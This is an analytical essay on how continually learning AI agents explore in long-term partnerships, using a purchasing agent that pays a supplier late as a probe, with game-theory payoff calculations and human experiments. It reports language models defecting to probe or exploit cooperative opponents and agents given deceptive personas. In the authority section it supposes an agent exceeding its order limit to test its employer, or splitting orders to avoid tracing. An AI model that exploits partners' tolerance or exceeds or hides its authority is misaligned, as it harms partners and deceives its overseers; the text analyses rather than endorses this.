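# Exploration by continually learning agents in long-term partnerships: what it costs and how to measure it

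## What counts as a probe, and why a learning agent makes one

Exploration means choosing an action in order to learn from it, even though another looks better given what the agent already knows. An AI agent that keeps learning after its release has to explore to some extent, because nobody can tell it in advance everything it will need to know. When it works with the same person, company or machine for months or years, some of its experiments affect that partner. A probe is such an experiment that departs from an established pattern of cooperation and that the partner can notice. A partner that notices has to guess why the agent changed its behavior, and may retaliate, trust the agent less or leave.

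Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy packaging from a single supplier. For twelve months the agent has paid every invoice on the due date, and the supplier has shipped every order promptly. In the thirteenth month, the agent pays a week late to see what the supplier will do. The company has the money, and nobody has asked for a delay.

### The game behind the late payment

The usual model for such a relationship is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, which means gaining at the partner's expense. Here the agent cooperates by paying on time and the supplier by shipping promptly. A player gets T (the temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (the reward) when both cooperate, P (the punishment) when both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The payoffs must satisfy T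 > R > P > S, and researchers commonly set them to 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, the agent's payoff comes first.

| | Supplier ships promptly | Supplier ships slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays on time | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent pays late | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent earns more this month by paying late, whatever the supplier does. The supplier can reason the same way about shipping slowly, but if the agent pays late and the supplier ships slowly, each gets 1 instead of 3.

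Repetition changes the calculation because each player can respond to what the other did before. To compare payoffs across time, game theorists multiply a payoff n rounds ahead by δⁿ, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. δ can represent impatience or the chance of another round. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a language model play against scripted opponents and told it before every move that the game had a 70% chance of continuing. With δ at 0.7, lasting mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10, and lasting mutual defection is worth about 3.3.

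How the supplier reacts to the late payment depends on its strategy. Four strategies recur in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes three of them, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes the fourth, grim trigger, among thirteen scripted opponents for language models.

- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A supplier of this type answers one late payment with one slow shipment.
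- Tit-for-two-tats cooperates unless the partner has defected twice in a row, so a single late payment goes unanswered.
- Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they moved differently. This supplier turns slow after the late payment. If the agent goes straight back to paying on time, the supplier stays slow, since slow shipping to a punctual customer earns it 5.
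- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects for ever.

All four suppliers would have behaved identically for the first twelve months. A year of punctual payment shows only how a supplier treats a punctual customer, which is the basic reason a learner might want to depart from the pattern. The model in *Tracking Representations* ran into this problem. It had to name its opponent's type from a list of five, and after reasoning it recognised an unconditional cooperator in about 88% of rounds but grim trigger in only 21%, roughly what guessing would give. Grim trigger looks just like unconditional cooperation until its opponent defects, and after that it looks like unconditional defection, at least to a model that saw only the last ten rounds.

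The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Li, a designer of tournament strategies, found a three-move opening that can identify any opponent from a familiar set. The opening begins with a defection, which ends any chance of cooperation with grim trigger, so Li played tit-for-tat for the first six rounds instead. This put cooperation at less risk, but Li learned less from it, because playing tit-for-tat can't distinguish between opponents that never defect first. Li's entry won its tournament, but only because Li had correctly guessed that the field would include few unconditional cooperators to exploit.

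Noise, or a trembling hand, is the chance that an intended action comes out as its opposite. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, set it at 10% for pairs of language-model agents, so neither agent could be sure whether the other had meant to defect. When two agents both play tit-for-tat, one slip starts a long run of alternating retaliation. Over a long game with noise, their average payoff approaches (T + R + P + S)/4, which is 2.25 with the usual numbers, compared with 3 for error-free play.

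Noise may have one benefit for a learner. In a tournament with 10% noise, two versions of Downing, a program that estimates how responsive its partner has been, finished ahead of tit-for-tat, although Downing had done badly in earlier tournaments without noise. This may be because accidental defections showed the program how partners react, without it having to defect on purpose. The purchasing agent might likewise have learned something from an old bank error, if there had been one.

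### Why a learner cannot simply stop

UC Irvine's *Class 3* lecture slides illustrate the choice with restaurants. Trying a new place is exploration, and going to the favourite is exploitation in the technical sense of making the best decision on current information. (In the rest of this text, "exploitation" has its everyday meaning of taking advantage of someone.) Suppose the favourite has averaged 7 out of 10 and the diner's only visit to another restaurant scored 5. A diner who always picks the higher average will never go back to the other restaurant, even if that visit fell on a bad night.

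The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy choice, a staple of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2015). With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the option with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks at random among all the options. If ε is 0.1 and there are two restaurants, half of the random picks land on the favourite, so the diner tries the other about one evening in twenty.

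A learner can let ε shrink as its estimates improve only if its world never changes. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises agents to "never stop exploring", because new and valuable information keeps arriving. A diner who eats at a favourite restaurant every week will notice if it gets worse, but if the diner has stopped exploring, they will never learn that a restaurant they rejected has hired a better cook, and will carry on with a habit that used to be right. Similarly, a purchasing agent that has stopped exploring won't discover that the supplier has new owners who would gladly accept later payment in return for larger orders. The paper also recommends looking for durable information, which stays relevant for longer. Knowing whether the supplier's accounts clerk was on holiday in March is little use by June, while its policy on late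 fees may hold for years.

Partnerships are difficult because the agent's actions change its partner, and much of this theory leaves that out. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) shows that a decision-maker in a changing environment has to keep gathering information, but it assumes that the decision-maker's actions do not influence how the environment changes. That is reasonable for restaurants, since a restaurant's cooking does not get worse because one customer ate elsewhere. It is a poor assumption for a supplier, because the late payment that tests the supplier also changes it somewhat.

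The supplier also can't easily tell that it is dealing with a learner. An epsilon-greedy agent with two actions and ε at 0.2 takes the action it rates lower 10% of the time. From outside, it is indistinguishable from a player that never explores but chooses the wrong action by mistake 10% of the time (a "tremble").

### Where exploration enters a deployed agent

Continual learning is learning that goes on during deployment, and for agents built on language models it can change several different things. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of multi-stage professional tasks, covers them with one equation:

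(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for what the software around the model retains, such as memories and skills, e for the experience available at step n, and U for the procedure that turns experience into an update. When developers freeze the weights, only s changes. The benchmark's team describes current agents such as Claude Cowork and Codex as relying mainly on predefined workflows for memory and skills that leave the agent some choice about what to keep and reuse.

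Weight updates come from supervised fine-tuning or from reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. Reinforcement learning can only reward actions the model has tried, so exploration comes from randomness in the model's choices. Suppose the purchasing agent pays late in one case out of fifty, and those cases happen to score well because the company held its cash longer. The next update will make late payment more common, even though the agent never set out to test anything. The update is also hard to undo. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that once experience is spread across a model's weights, it is hard to tell how far its influence reaches or to delete it.

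Stored memory is easier to inspect. The agent, or the software around it, writes entries such as "supplier charged no fee for payment on day 37" and retrieves them later. The agent explores when it acts to fill a gap in the record or to check an old entry. Old entries need checking. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, warns that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence simply because it is retrieved more strongly.

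An agent may also revise its own skills and instructions, for example by changing "pay on the due date" to "pay within seven days of the due date". It explores when it tries out the new wording. The risk is that the agent adopts the change as standard practice after one lucky trial. Ding and colleagues describe skills that are distilled from a single success and then replayed in situations they no longer fit.

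An agent can probe without any of these mechanisms. In the noisy games of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, the model was Gemma-3-12B with fixed weights, and only the game history in its prompt carried over between rounds. In one game without messages, two copies with neutral instructions cooperated until one defected in round 6. In its written reasoning, it described the move as a "calculated risk" to "probe the opponent's strategy". The two copies then retaliated out of step with each other, and by round 20 had settled into mutual defection, which lasted until the game ended at round 30. This is a single illustrative game, and a model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acted. Still, a model trained on enough text about strategy can evidently propose a test without a learning algorithm that requires one.

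### The definition and its look-alikes

To count as a probe, an action must be exploratory, it must break an existing pattern of cooperation, and the partner must be able to notice it, either immediately or later, for example in an audit.

Defection always has the higher payoff in the current round of a prisoner's dilemma, so exploration has to be judged over the expected life of the partnership. An action counts as exploratory if another one looked better over that time, leaving aside what the agent might learn. It also counts if the purpose of learning lies in a rule that someone else wrote. For example, an epsilon-greedy agent doesn't choose its random actions to answer a particular question, but its designer included them so that it would learn.

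An agent can also explore by cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, the model in *Tracking Representations* often mistook its partner for an unconditional defector after a run of mutual defections, and it became more inclined to defect as the game went on. It could have tested that belief by cooperating once and watching the response. Such a move is exploration but not a probe, because there is no cooperation left to depart from.

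The supplier in the invented case gets its money a week late, which could have happened for several quite different reasons. A useful test is whether the agent would still have paid late if it had already known how the supplier would react.

| Reason for the late payment | Would the agent have paid late knowing the reaction? | The next invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | No, there would have been nothing to find out | Depends on how the supplier responded |
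| Error | It never meant to pay late | On time |
| Deliberate exploitation | Yes, it was counting on the supplier to put up with it | Late again |
| Change of policy after an update | Yes, its new rule sets a later date | Late again, and perhaps for other suppliers too |
| Principled refusal | Yes, it objects to the invoice and accepts the consequences | Late until someone settles the objection |

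The supplier cannot see the middle column and has to wait a month to see the last one. Even then, a probe that met no resistance may turn into exploitation, and from that point the records of the probe and the exploitation look the same.

Errors at least leave a trace in the agent's internal activations. In their games with noise, Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave some agents a deceptive persona and looked at rounds in which such an agent promised to cooperate and a defection followed. Sometimes the agent had intended to defect, and sometimes it had intended to cooperate but noise reversed the move. A classifier using the model's internal activations separated the two cases perfectly, while one using only the messages did little better than chance. There were only 25 noise cases, so the perfect score deserves some caution. The result also doesn't help distinguish a probe from exploitation,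 because the agent intends to defect in both. After an error, an honest agent can make amends. The economist Robert Sugden, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, considered players who know when they have made a mistake, although their partners do not, and who atone by cooperating more than usual in later rounds. An exploiter could imitate the apology but would lose payoff by atoning.

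Exploitation can begin with a move that looks much like a probe. In one game from *Tracking Representations*, the model cooperated for seven rounds with an opponent that always cooperates, defected in round 8 and never cooperated again in the remaining 23 rounds. The later defections are plainly exploitation. In another game against the same kind of opponent, the model's estimate that it faced an unconditional cooperator rose a few sentences before it decided to defect. The round 8 defection in the first game is harder to classify. Tit-for-tat or grim trigger would also have produced seven rounds of mutual cooperation, so defecting gave the model information about its opponent's strategy, whether or not it defected for that reason.

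A change of policy is often the most innocent of the behaviors that look like probes, and the most confusing for the partner. An update has altered the agent's weights or rewritten an instruction, and the agent now consistently does the new thing without trying to learn anything from it. The agent may not be able to report that anything changed. But if the developer released the update to compare two payment rules, the developer is running a real experiment. It seems right to call the late payment a probe in that case too, since it costs the supplier the same amount and yields the same sort of knowledge.

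A refusal can be meant to provoke a reaction rather than to uphold a principle. *Does playful teasing help great apes learn about social relationships?* (Winkler and Cartmill, 2026) describes "provocative non-compliance", a form of teasing in which a child or an ape refuses a request, or carries it out wrongly, to provoke. The paper connects teasing with the biologist Amotz Zahavi's idea of bond-testing, in which an animal imposes a small burden on a companion to learn how much the companion values the relationship. The burden is essential because the companion's tolerance would reveal nothing if there were nothing to tolerate. It also makes the test risky, since the companion may become aggressive or withdraw. A principled refusal does not depend on the reaction in this way. If the purchasing agent withholds payment because an invoice looks fraudulent, it should treat a patient supplier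 and a furious one the same way until someone has explained the invoice.

### Hard cases

If an agent has written formal emails to a supplier for a year and then opens one with a joke, the supplier will notice, and the agent may well be trying something out. But in most business relationships nobody has agreed to formality or relies on it, so the joke changes the agent's style without affecting the cooperation, and it isn't a probe. A change of tone is a probe when the partner depends on the tone, as when an agent that has been reliably gentle with a grieving user turns brisk to see whether the user minds. Winkler and Cartmill place teasing on a spectrum from pure play to pure aggression, and the line between an ordinary change of tone and a probe is probably no sharper. The test is whether the change makes the partner worse off in a way they had reason not to expect.

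Whether an unusually low opening bid counts as a probe depends on the pattern the two firms have established. Buyers and sellers generally expect opening bids to vary, and a seller can easily decline one, so a low bid is ordinarily exploration within the rules. But if these two firms have for years opened close to the final price to save each other's time, the same bid breaks an understanding and counts as a probe. With a new partner there is no understanding to break and no accumulated trust to damage, so Li's opening defection, tried on a stranger, would be exploration but not a probe. This result is slightly awkward, since the stranger may resent the defection just as much as an established partner would.

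The third case is an action slightly beyond the agent's authority. The company lets the agent place orders of up to €10,000, and it places one for €10,300 to see whether anyone objects. The partner here is the agent's own employer. The order is a probe if the agent chose it for that purpose and the employer can discover it. It is an error if the agent was working from an outdated limit. This can easily happen, since Ding and colleagues note that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire. If the agent splits the order so that no one could ever trace it, the order no longer meets the definition, and the conduct is worse. We use the term for experiments that strain a relationship, but calling an order a probe does not excuse it, because exceeding a limit is a breach of authority even when the motive is curiosity.

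### What the agent is looking for

Probes also differ in how the agent would use the answer. The purchasing agent might suspect that the supplier would prefer larger orders paid later, in which case a late payment could be a clumsy first step towards terms that suit both firms. Or it might suspect that the supplier is too small to enforce its invoices, though the supplier would see the same late payment in both cases.

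The payoffs limit how often the charitable reading can be right. In the standard game, mutual cooperation gives the pair 6 points in total, against 5 when one side defects and 2 when both do. If the agent already knows these numbers, no departure from mutual cooperation can uncover an outcome that is better for the two together. It can only reveal the partner's strategy, and the most obvious way to use a partner's tolerance of defection is to defect more. A more respectable reason to test that tolerance is that an agent that expects to make mistakes needs to know how many its partner will forgive. But a search for joint gains only makes sense when the agent is unsure of the payoffs or when more than two actions are available. Real commerce usually meets both conditions, but there the agent can often simply propose the new terms.

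An agent's behavior after a test is better evidence of the test's purpose than the test itself. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a scripted player called Prober, which defects early on. If the opponent keeps cooperating, Prober classifies it as a cooperative partner and plays tit-for-tat for the rest of the match. If one line of the script were changed so that Prober kept defecting against anyone who let the early defection pass, the same opening would be a search for players to exploit.

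## What one exploratory defection costs against different partners

Suppose the purchasing agent pays one invoice late. How much payoff the agent loses depends on the supplier's strategy and on what the agent does in the following months. With the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and a discount factor of 0.95, unbroken cooperation gives each side a discounted total payoff of 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60. If the discount factor is the probability that the partnership continues for another month, the partnership lasts 20 months on average.

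### The price list

Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against a single defection. The agent gets 5 in the month of the late payment and 3 in every later month, which comes to 5 + 0.95 × 60 = 62, a gain of 2. The supplier gets nothing in the first month and then 57, so it loses 3. An unconditional cooperator would respond to one late payment the same way.

A tit-for-tat supplier retaliates by shipping slowly the next month. If the agent pays on time that month, cooperation resumes in the third month, and the agent's total is 5 + 0 + 0.95² × 60 = 59.15. If the agent also plays tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting forever, and the agent gets 5 every second month, worth 5/(1 − 0.95²) = 51.28. Against a grim-trigger supplier, the agent gets 5 once and then 1 in every later month, worth 24 in total.

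The table below compares each case with unbroken cooperation. The relationship cost is how much the probe reduces the partnership's value, measured here as the sum of both sides' losses.

| Supplier's strategy | What the agent does next | Agent's payoffs | Agent's net result | Supplier's net result | Relationship cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | Cooperates | 5, 3, 3, 3 … | +2.00 | −3.00 | 1.00 |
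| Win-stay lose-shift | Defects once more, then cooperates | 5, 1, 3, 3 … | +0.10 | −4.90 | 4.80 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates | 5, 0, 3, 3 … | −0.85 | −1.10 | 1.95 |
| Tit-for-tat | Plays tit-for-tat | 5, 0, 5, 0 … | −8.72 | −11.28 | 20.00 |
| Grim trigger | Defects for ever | 5, 1, 1, 1 … | −36.00 | −41.00 | 77.00 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperates for ever | 5, 0, 0, 0 … | −55.00 | +35.00 | 20.00 |

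In both tit-for-tat rows, the agent starts by making the same late payment to the same supplier. It loses ten times as much in the second row because it won't accept one month of retaliation. An agent therefore needs to know before it probes how it will respond to retaliation.

In every row but the last, the supplier does worse than the agent. An agent that counts only its own payoffs would record probing a tit-for-two-tats supplier as a gain of 2, although the supplier lost 3 and the pair lost 1. The tit-for-tat supplier loses less than the tit-for-two-tats supplier because its slow shipment a month later earns it 5.

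Win-stay lose-shift produces both the best and the worst results in the agent's range. This supplier stays slow towards a customer who pays on time, so the agent has to pay late a second time to restore cooperation. The small profit in the better case depends on the payoffs. One defection followed by one month of mutual defection leaves the deviator worse off only if the discount factor exceeds (T − R)/(R − P). With these numbers that threshold is 1, so no agent is patient enough to be deterred.

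Win-stay lose-shift deters defection much better in the donation game used in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A player who cooperates gives up c, and the partner gains b. Between two learners, win-stay lose-shift is stable if the discount factor exceeds c/(b − c), and grim trigger is stable if it exceeds c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, as in the paper, these thresholds are 0.25 and 0.2. At a discount factor of 0.95, the same two-month detour against win-stay lose-shift would reduce the agent's discounted payoff by 2.8.

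When both partners explore, two players using grim trigger never return to cooperation after an exploratory defection, while two using win-stay lose-shift defect together once and then resume cooperation. In simulations with an exploration rate that fell from 1 to 0.01, learners that began by always defecting switched to win-stay lose-shift. Grim trigger became unstable for very patient learners that rarely explored.

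### What the answer is worth

A probe might be worthwhile if the agent can use what it learns. In *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999) estimate the benefit of exploration by its value of information, the expected improvement in later decisions. A fact that would not change any decision has no value in this sense.

Suppose the agent is sure that the supplier is either an unconditional cooperator, with probability p, or a grim trigger. A purely selfish agent that finds an unconditional cooperator can pay late for ever and collect 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100, which is 40 more than cooperation would bring. If the supplier is a grim trigger, the agent loses 36. The gamble pays when

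40p > 36(1 − p), or p > 36/76 ≈ 0.47.

At p = 0.3, for instance, the agent should expect to lose 13.2 by paying late. Knowing the supplier's type in advance would be worth 0.3 × 40 = 12, since the agent could then exploit a cooperator and keep paying a grim trigger on time. But the agent can only learn the type by paying late, which ends cooperation if the supplier is a grim trigger.

In *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, Chakraborty and Stone (2008) use this same pair of opponents to show that no learner can guarantee optimal play against every partner. Their own algorithm assumes that in any situation it has not yet seen, the opponent will do whatever is best for the learner, so it tries everything. Against an opponent that permanently closes off part of the game, it is guaranteed to find only the best policy given what it has learned. For the purchasing agent,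 that could mean mutual defection.

"Probe" is an odd name for the late payment in this case, because the agent cannot use what it learns. Once the agent has defected, its best course is to keep defecting against either type, since the cooperator tolerates it and the grim trigger will never cooperate again. The agent could ignore the supplier's next shipment, because the information comes after the one decision it could have improved. All of the expected profit comes from the chance that the supplier is easy to exploit.

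Information does matter if the alternative to the unconditional cooperator is tit-for-tat. The agent can pay late once, pay the next invoice on time while it watches the supplier's response, and then decide what to do. This plan gains 38.1 against the cooperator, slightly less than 40 because of the month spent watching, and loses 0.85 against tit-for-tat. A selfish agent would therefore run the test if it thought there was more than about a 2% chance that the supplier was an unconditional cooperator.

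Both calculations assume that the agent will exploit a tolerant partner. An agent that would not do so goes back to paying on time if it finds an unconditional cooperator, and gains only the extra 2 from the late payment itself. If it finds a grim trigger, it loses about 37, including the month in which it pays on time before seeing the supplier's reaction. Counting only its own payoff, the late payment is worthwhile only if p is above about 0.95. Even then, the agent learns nothing it would act on, because it would have cooperated with either supplier anyway. If the agent also counts the supplier's losses, the late payment lowers the pair's combined payoff by at least 1 in the best case and by more in every other case.

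Such an agent might still want to know how the supplier would react to an accidental late payment, because the answer could change whether it pays for a second check on every invoice. But paying late on purpose is a poor way to find out. If the supplier plays grim trigger, the test causes the loss that the second check was meant to prevent.

Chakraborty and Stone's solution is to restart with a new partner from the same population who knows nothing of what came before. Their example is an auctioneer who repeatedly sells to the same pool of bidders. Restarts make a probe much more attractive to an exploiter. Suppose the purchasing agent has several suppliers it knows are of the same type, again with p = 0.3. Testing one still loses 13.2 on average, but each of the others adds an expected 0.3 × 38 = 11.4, because the agent can start exploiting them a month later if the test shows that they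 are exploitable. With two more suppliers, the expected gain exceeds the loss. This works only if the suppliers do not talk to each other. In the reputation model of Geng and colleagues, partners refuse to cooperate with anyone they know has a bad reputation, so defecting against one partner can lead others to stop cooperating too.

### Patience and the months that remain

More patient agents lose more from retaliation. For an agent with discount factor δ, the net gain from one defection is 2 − 3δ against tit-for-tat, if the agent accepts the retaliation, and 2 − 2δ/(1 − δ) against grim trigger. The last column assumes the partner is either an unconditional cooperator or a grim trigger. A selfish agent would defect if the probability of an unconditional cooperator were above the value shown, 1 − 1/(2δ).

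| Discount factor | Tit-for-tat, agent accepts retaliation | Grim trigger | Selfish agent defects if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | −0.10 | −2.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | −0.85 | −36.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | −0.97 | −196.00 | 0.49 |

If the agent defects once against tit-for-tat and then restores cooperation, its loss stays below 1 however long the future, but the loss from defecting against a grim trigger has no upper limit. At a discount factor of 0.5, the agent is indifferent between defecting and cooperating even if it knows that it faces a grim trigger. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports an experiment with the same threshold. People played against a robot that they knew to be a grim trigger, and their best policy was to cooperate whenever the chance of another round was above 0.5.

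Patience does little to protect the supplier from a selfish agent, since the threshold for p never rises above one half. A patient agent has more to lose if the supplier is a grim trigger, but it also has more months in which to exploit a cooperator. These effects nearly balance in the long run, because permanent defection earns 2 less per month than cooperation against a grim trigger and 2 more against a cooperator.

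If both sides know when the contract ends, the threshold falls as the end approaches. With twelve months left and δ at 0.95, defecting for the rest of the contract gains 18.4 against an unconditional cooperator and loses 14.4 against a grim trigger, so the agent defects if p is above 0.44. With three months left, the threshold is 0.23. With two months left, the agent gains 0.1 even against a grim trigger, so it would pay late whatever it believes about the supplier. By then it has almost no time to use what it learns, which is some reason to doubt that a late payment in the last weeks of a contract is meant to test the supplier's tolerance.

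### Letting the learner do the sums

*Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) describes a program that could calculate losses like these for itself. The paper models an opponent's strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, where the current state determines each move. Grim trigger needs two states, one for before the first defection and one for after it. The program inferred an automaton from the opponent's past moves and calculated the best strategy against it.

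A learner that trusts a single model of its partner has no reason to test that model. After a year of punctual shipments, the simplest automaton consistent with the record is one that always cooperates, and the best reply to it is to always defect. In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, Carmel and Markovitch (1998) therefore gave the learner a distribution over several models. The learner looks ahead through possible continuations of the game and rates each action by its expected long-run reward, including any gain from knowing the opponent better.

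Suppose the purchasing agent thinks its partner is an unconditional cooperator with probability 10% and tit-for-tat with probability 90%. If it pays on time, its expected total is 60 and it learns nothing about the partner. If it pays late, the next shipment reveals the partner's type. A prompt shipment identifies the cooperator and leads to a total of 98.1, while a slow one identifies tit-for-tat and leads to 59.15. The expected total from paying late is therefore 63.0, so a selfish agent pays late. If the probability of a cooperator were 1%, that total would be 59.5 and the agent would pay on time. An epsilon-greedy learner would sometimes pay late in both cases because it explores without comparing these totals.

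Carmel and Markovitch (1997) tested the model-based approach in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*. Their learner did better than non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learners, and adding exploration improved its results significantly. In the 1998 experiments, lookahead exploration beat other ways of exploring. The stated purpose of exploration in the 1997 paper is to exploit rivals later, and the measure of success was the learner's own payoff. These experiments therefore show that planned probing benefits the prober, but not how it affects a partnership.

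Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because, with two actions on each side, every further round multiplies the number of possible histories by four, and ten rounds give more than a million. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* reports that a Bayesian lookahead learner usually found the best actions very quickly, but would explore more only if its planning tree grew exponentially. A learner that doesn't look months ahead misses the benefits of a test and takes into account mainly the losses.

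### The Bayesian version

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to a learner that is unsure of the payoffs as well as of its partner. For a repeated game with known payoffs, their equations reduce to

Q(a, b) = Σ Pr(a′ | b) [r(a, a′) + δV(b′)], with V(b) = max Q(a, b).

Here b is the learner's current belief about its partner, a is the learner's action, and r is the payoff. The sum runs over the partner's possible actions a′. After seeing a′, the learner updates its belief to b′, and V(b′) is the value of acting as well as possible from then on. V(b′) already includes the benefit of the better decisions that a test makes possible, so the learner needs no separate rule for exploring.

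Solving the equations exactly is usually infeasible, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tried two approximations. One plans a single step ahead, and the other adds to each action's estimated value a bonus for learning its true value. They tested both on a penalty game, in which two players always receive the same payoff. The players can coordinate in either of two ways worth 10 points or in a safe way worth 2, but they lose 20 points if they aim for different 10-point outcomes.

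Older methods that explored optimistically reached a 10-point outcome in nearly all of their 30 runs, but incurred so many penalties that both Bayesian learners collected more discounted reward. At a discount factor of 0.95, the one-step learner settled for the safe outcome in 16 runs and the bonus learner in only one. When the penalty rose to 100 and the learners began with good information about the payoffs, both chose the safe outcome in most runs. WoLF-PHC, a general-purpose learner that uses none of these techniques, beat the bonus learner on the original game at a discount factor of 0.75. The experiments support weighing the losses from exploration against its benefits, though not every method of approximating that tradeoff works well.

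The partners in the penalty game want the same thing, and neither has a reason to retaliate. The learners also used a very simple model of each other, in which the partner plays each action about as often as it has in the past, whatever the learner does. The general theory allows for partners that respond to history, but this model does not. For example, a purchasing agent using it would start with one imaginary prompt shipment and one imaginary slow one. After twelve real prompt shipments, it would put the chance of the next being prompt at 13/14. It would then expect 4.7 a month from paying late and 2.8 from paying on time. These estimates include no loss from retaliation because the model assumes that paying late doesn't affect how the supplier behaves.

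### Partners the model leaves out

A milder form of the same problem can arise with any list of partner types. In the lookahead example, the agent assigned a 10% probability to an unconditional cooperator and 90% to tit-for-tat, and it expected to gain 3.0 by paying late. Suppose 10% of such suppliers are actually unconditional cooperators, 80% play tit-for-tat and 10% are grim triggers. The same plan now loses about 0.7 on average, because the agent loses nearly 38 against a grim trigger, including losses from two months of failed attempts to restore cooperation.

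The agent cannot correct the mistake by observing more. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each type by how well that type predicts the new evidence, so a type that starts at zero stays there. Neither of the agent's two types would ever keep shipping slowly after a punctual payment, so when the supplier does, both probabilities fall to zero and the rule cannot produce an updated belief. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier acknowledge that inaccurate priors can easily mislead their learner, and they leave the design of realistic partner models as an open problem.

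Panella and Gmytrasiewicz later widened the list in *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs*, spreading the agent's belief over a flexible family of finite-state machines instead of a few named strategies. This makes the agent less likely to meet a partner that it had ruled out from the start. It still has to decide how much probability to give to unforgiving partners before its first probe. That probability can't be estimated from years of smooth cooperation, so it has to come from another source, such as experiments on how people respond to a defection.

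## How people respond when a partner defects

Before it pays late, the purchasing agent would benefit from knowing how many suppliers would overlook the late payment, how many would retaliate for a while, and how many would never cooperate again. Economists have measured how common these responses are among people who play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. They distinguish leniency, which means not retaliating after a partner's first defection, from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after retaliating. Tit-for-two-tats is lenient, tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, and grim trigger is neither.

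### Games in which accidents happen

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play against anonymous partners in a Harvard laboratory. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average before players changed partners. In most sessions the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the intended one. The instructions explained all of this.

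Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, so the ratio of benefit to cost was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. At the lowest ratio, constant defection was the only equilibrium, the only pattern of play in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. At the other three, cooperation could also be an equilibrium. Further sessions at a ratio of 4 used an error rate of 1/16 or no errors.

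The experimenters measured leniency in games where both players had cooperated in every round until one defected, by counting how often the other player cooperated in the next round. They measured forgiveness among players who had started out cooperating, had suffered a defection and had just defected themselves, by counting how often these players cooperated again in the next round.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Error rate | Cooperation overall | Leniency | Forgiveness |
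|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

In the noisy games where cooperation was an equilibrium, players let a first defection pass 63 to 77% of the time. In games without noise, including two earlier experiments that the team reanalysed, they did so 13 to 42% of the time. Forgiveness was rarer, despite the paper's title. It ranged from 18 to 33% with an error rate of 1/8, against 6 to 28% without noise, and came close to half only in the sessions with an error rate of 1/16. A prober therefore has a better chance of avoiding retaliation than of ending it once it starts.

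The three treatments at a ratio of 4 give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in error rate. Leniency rose from 42% without errors to 77% at the lower error rate and 66% at the higher one, although the rise to 66% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that people were more lenient at the lower error rate. One possible reason is that players at that rate met fewer habitual defectors, who made up an estimated 11% of the group, compared with 23% at the higher rate.

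Leniency also depended on how much players had to lose, and was far lower at a ratio of 1.5, where cooperation was unlikely to last. After the main experiment, players could give money to a stranger, and those who gave more were no more lenient. The team concluded that leniency was mostly strategic. If so, a supplier that earns little from a customer has little reason to overlook a late payment, even if its staff are kind.

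### The strategies behind the averages

Averages don't show how many people play grim trigger, the strategy that caused most of the damage in the earlier calculations. To estimate that number, Fudenberg and colleagues listed 20 strategies, some taken from players' own descriptions, and assumed that each player followed one of them through the last four games, apart from occasional mistakes.

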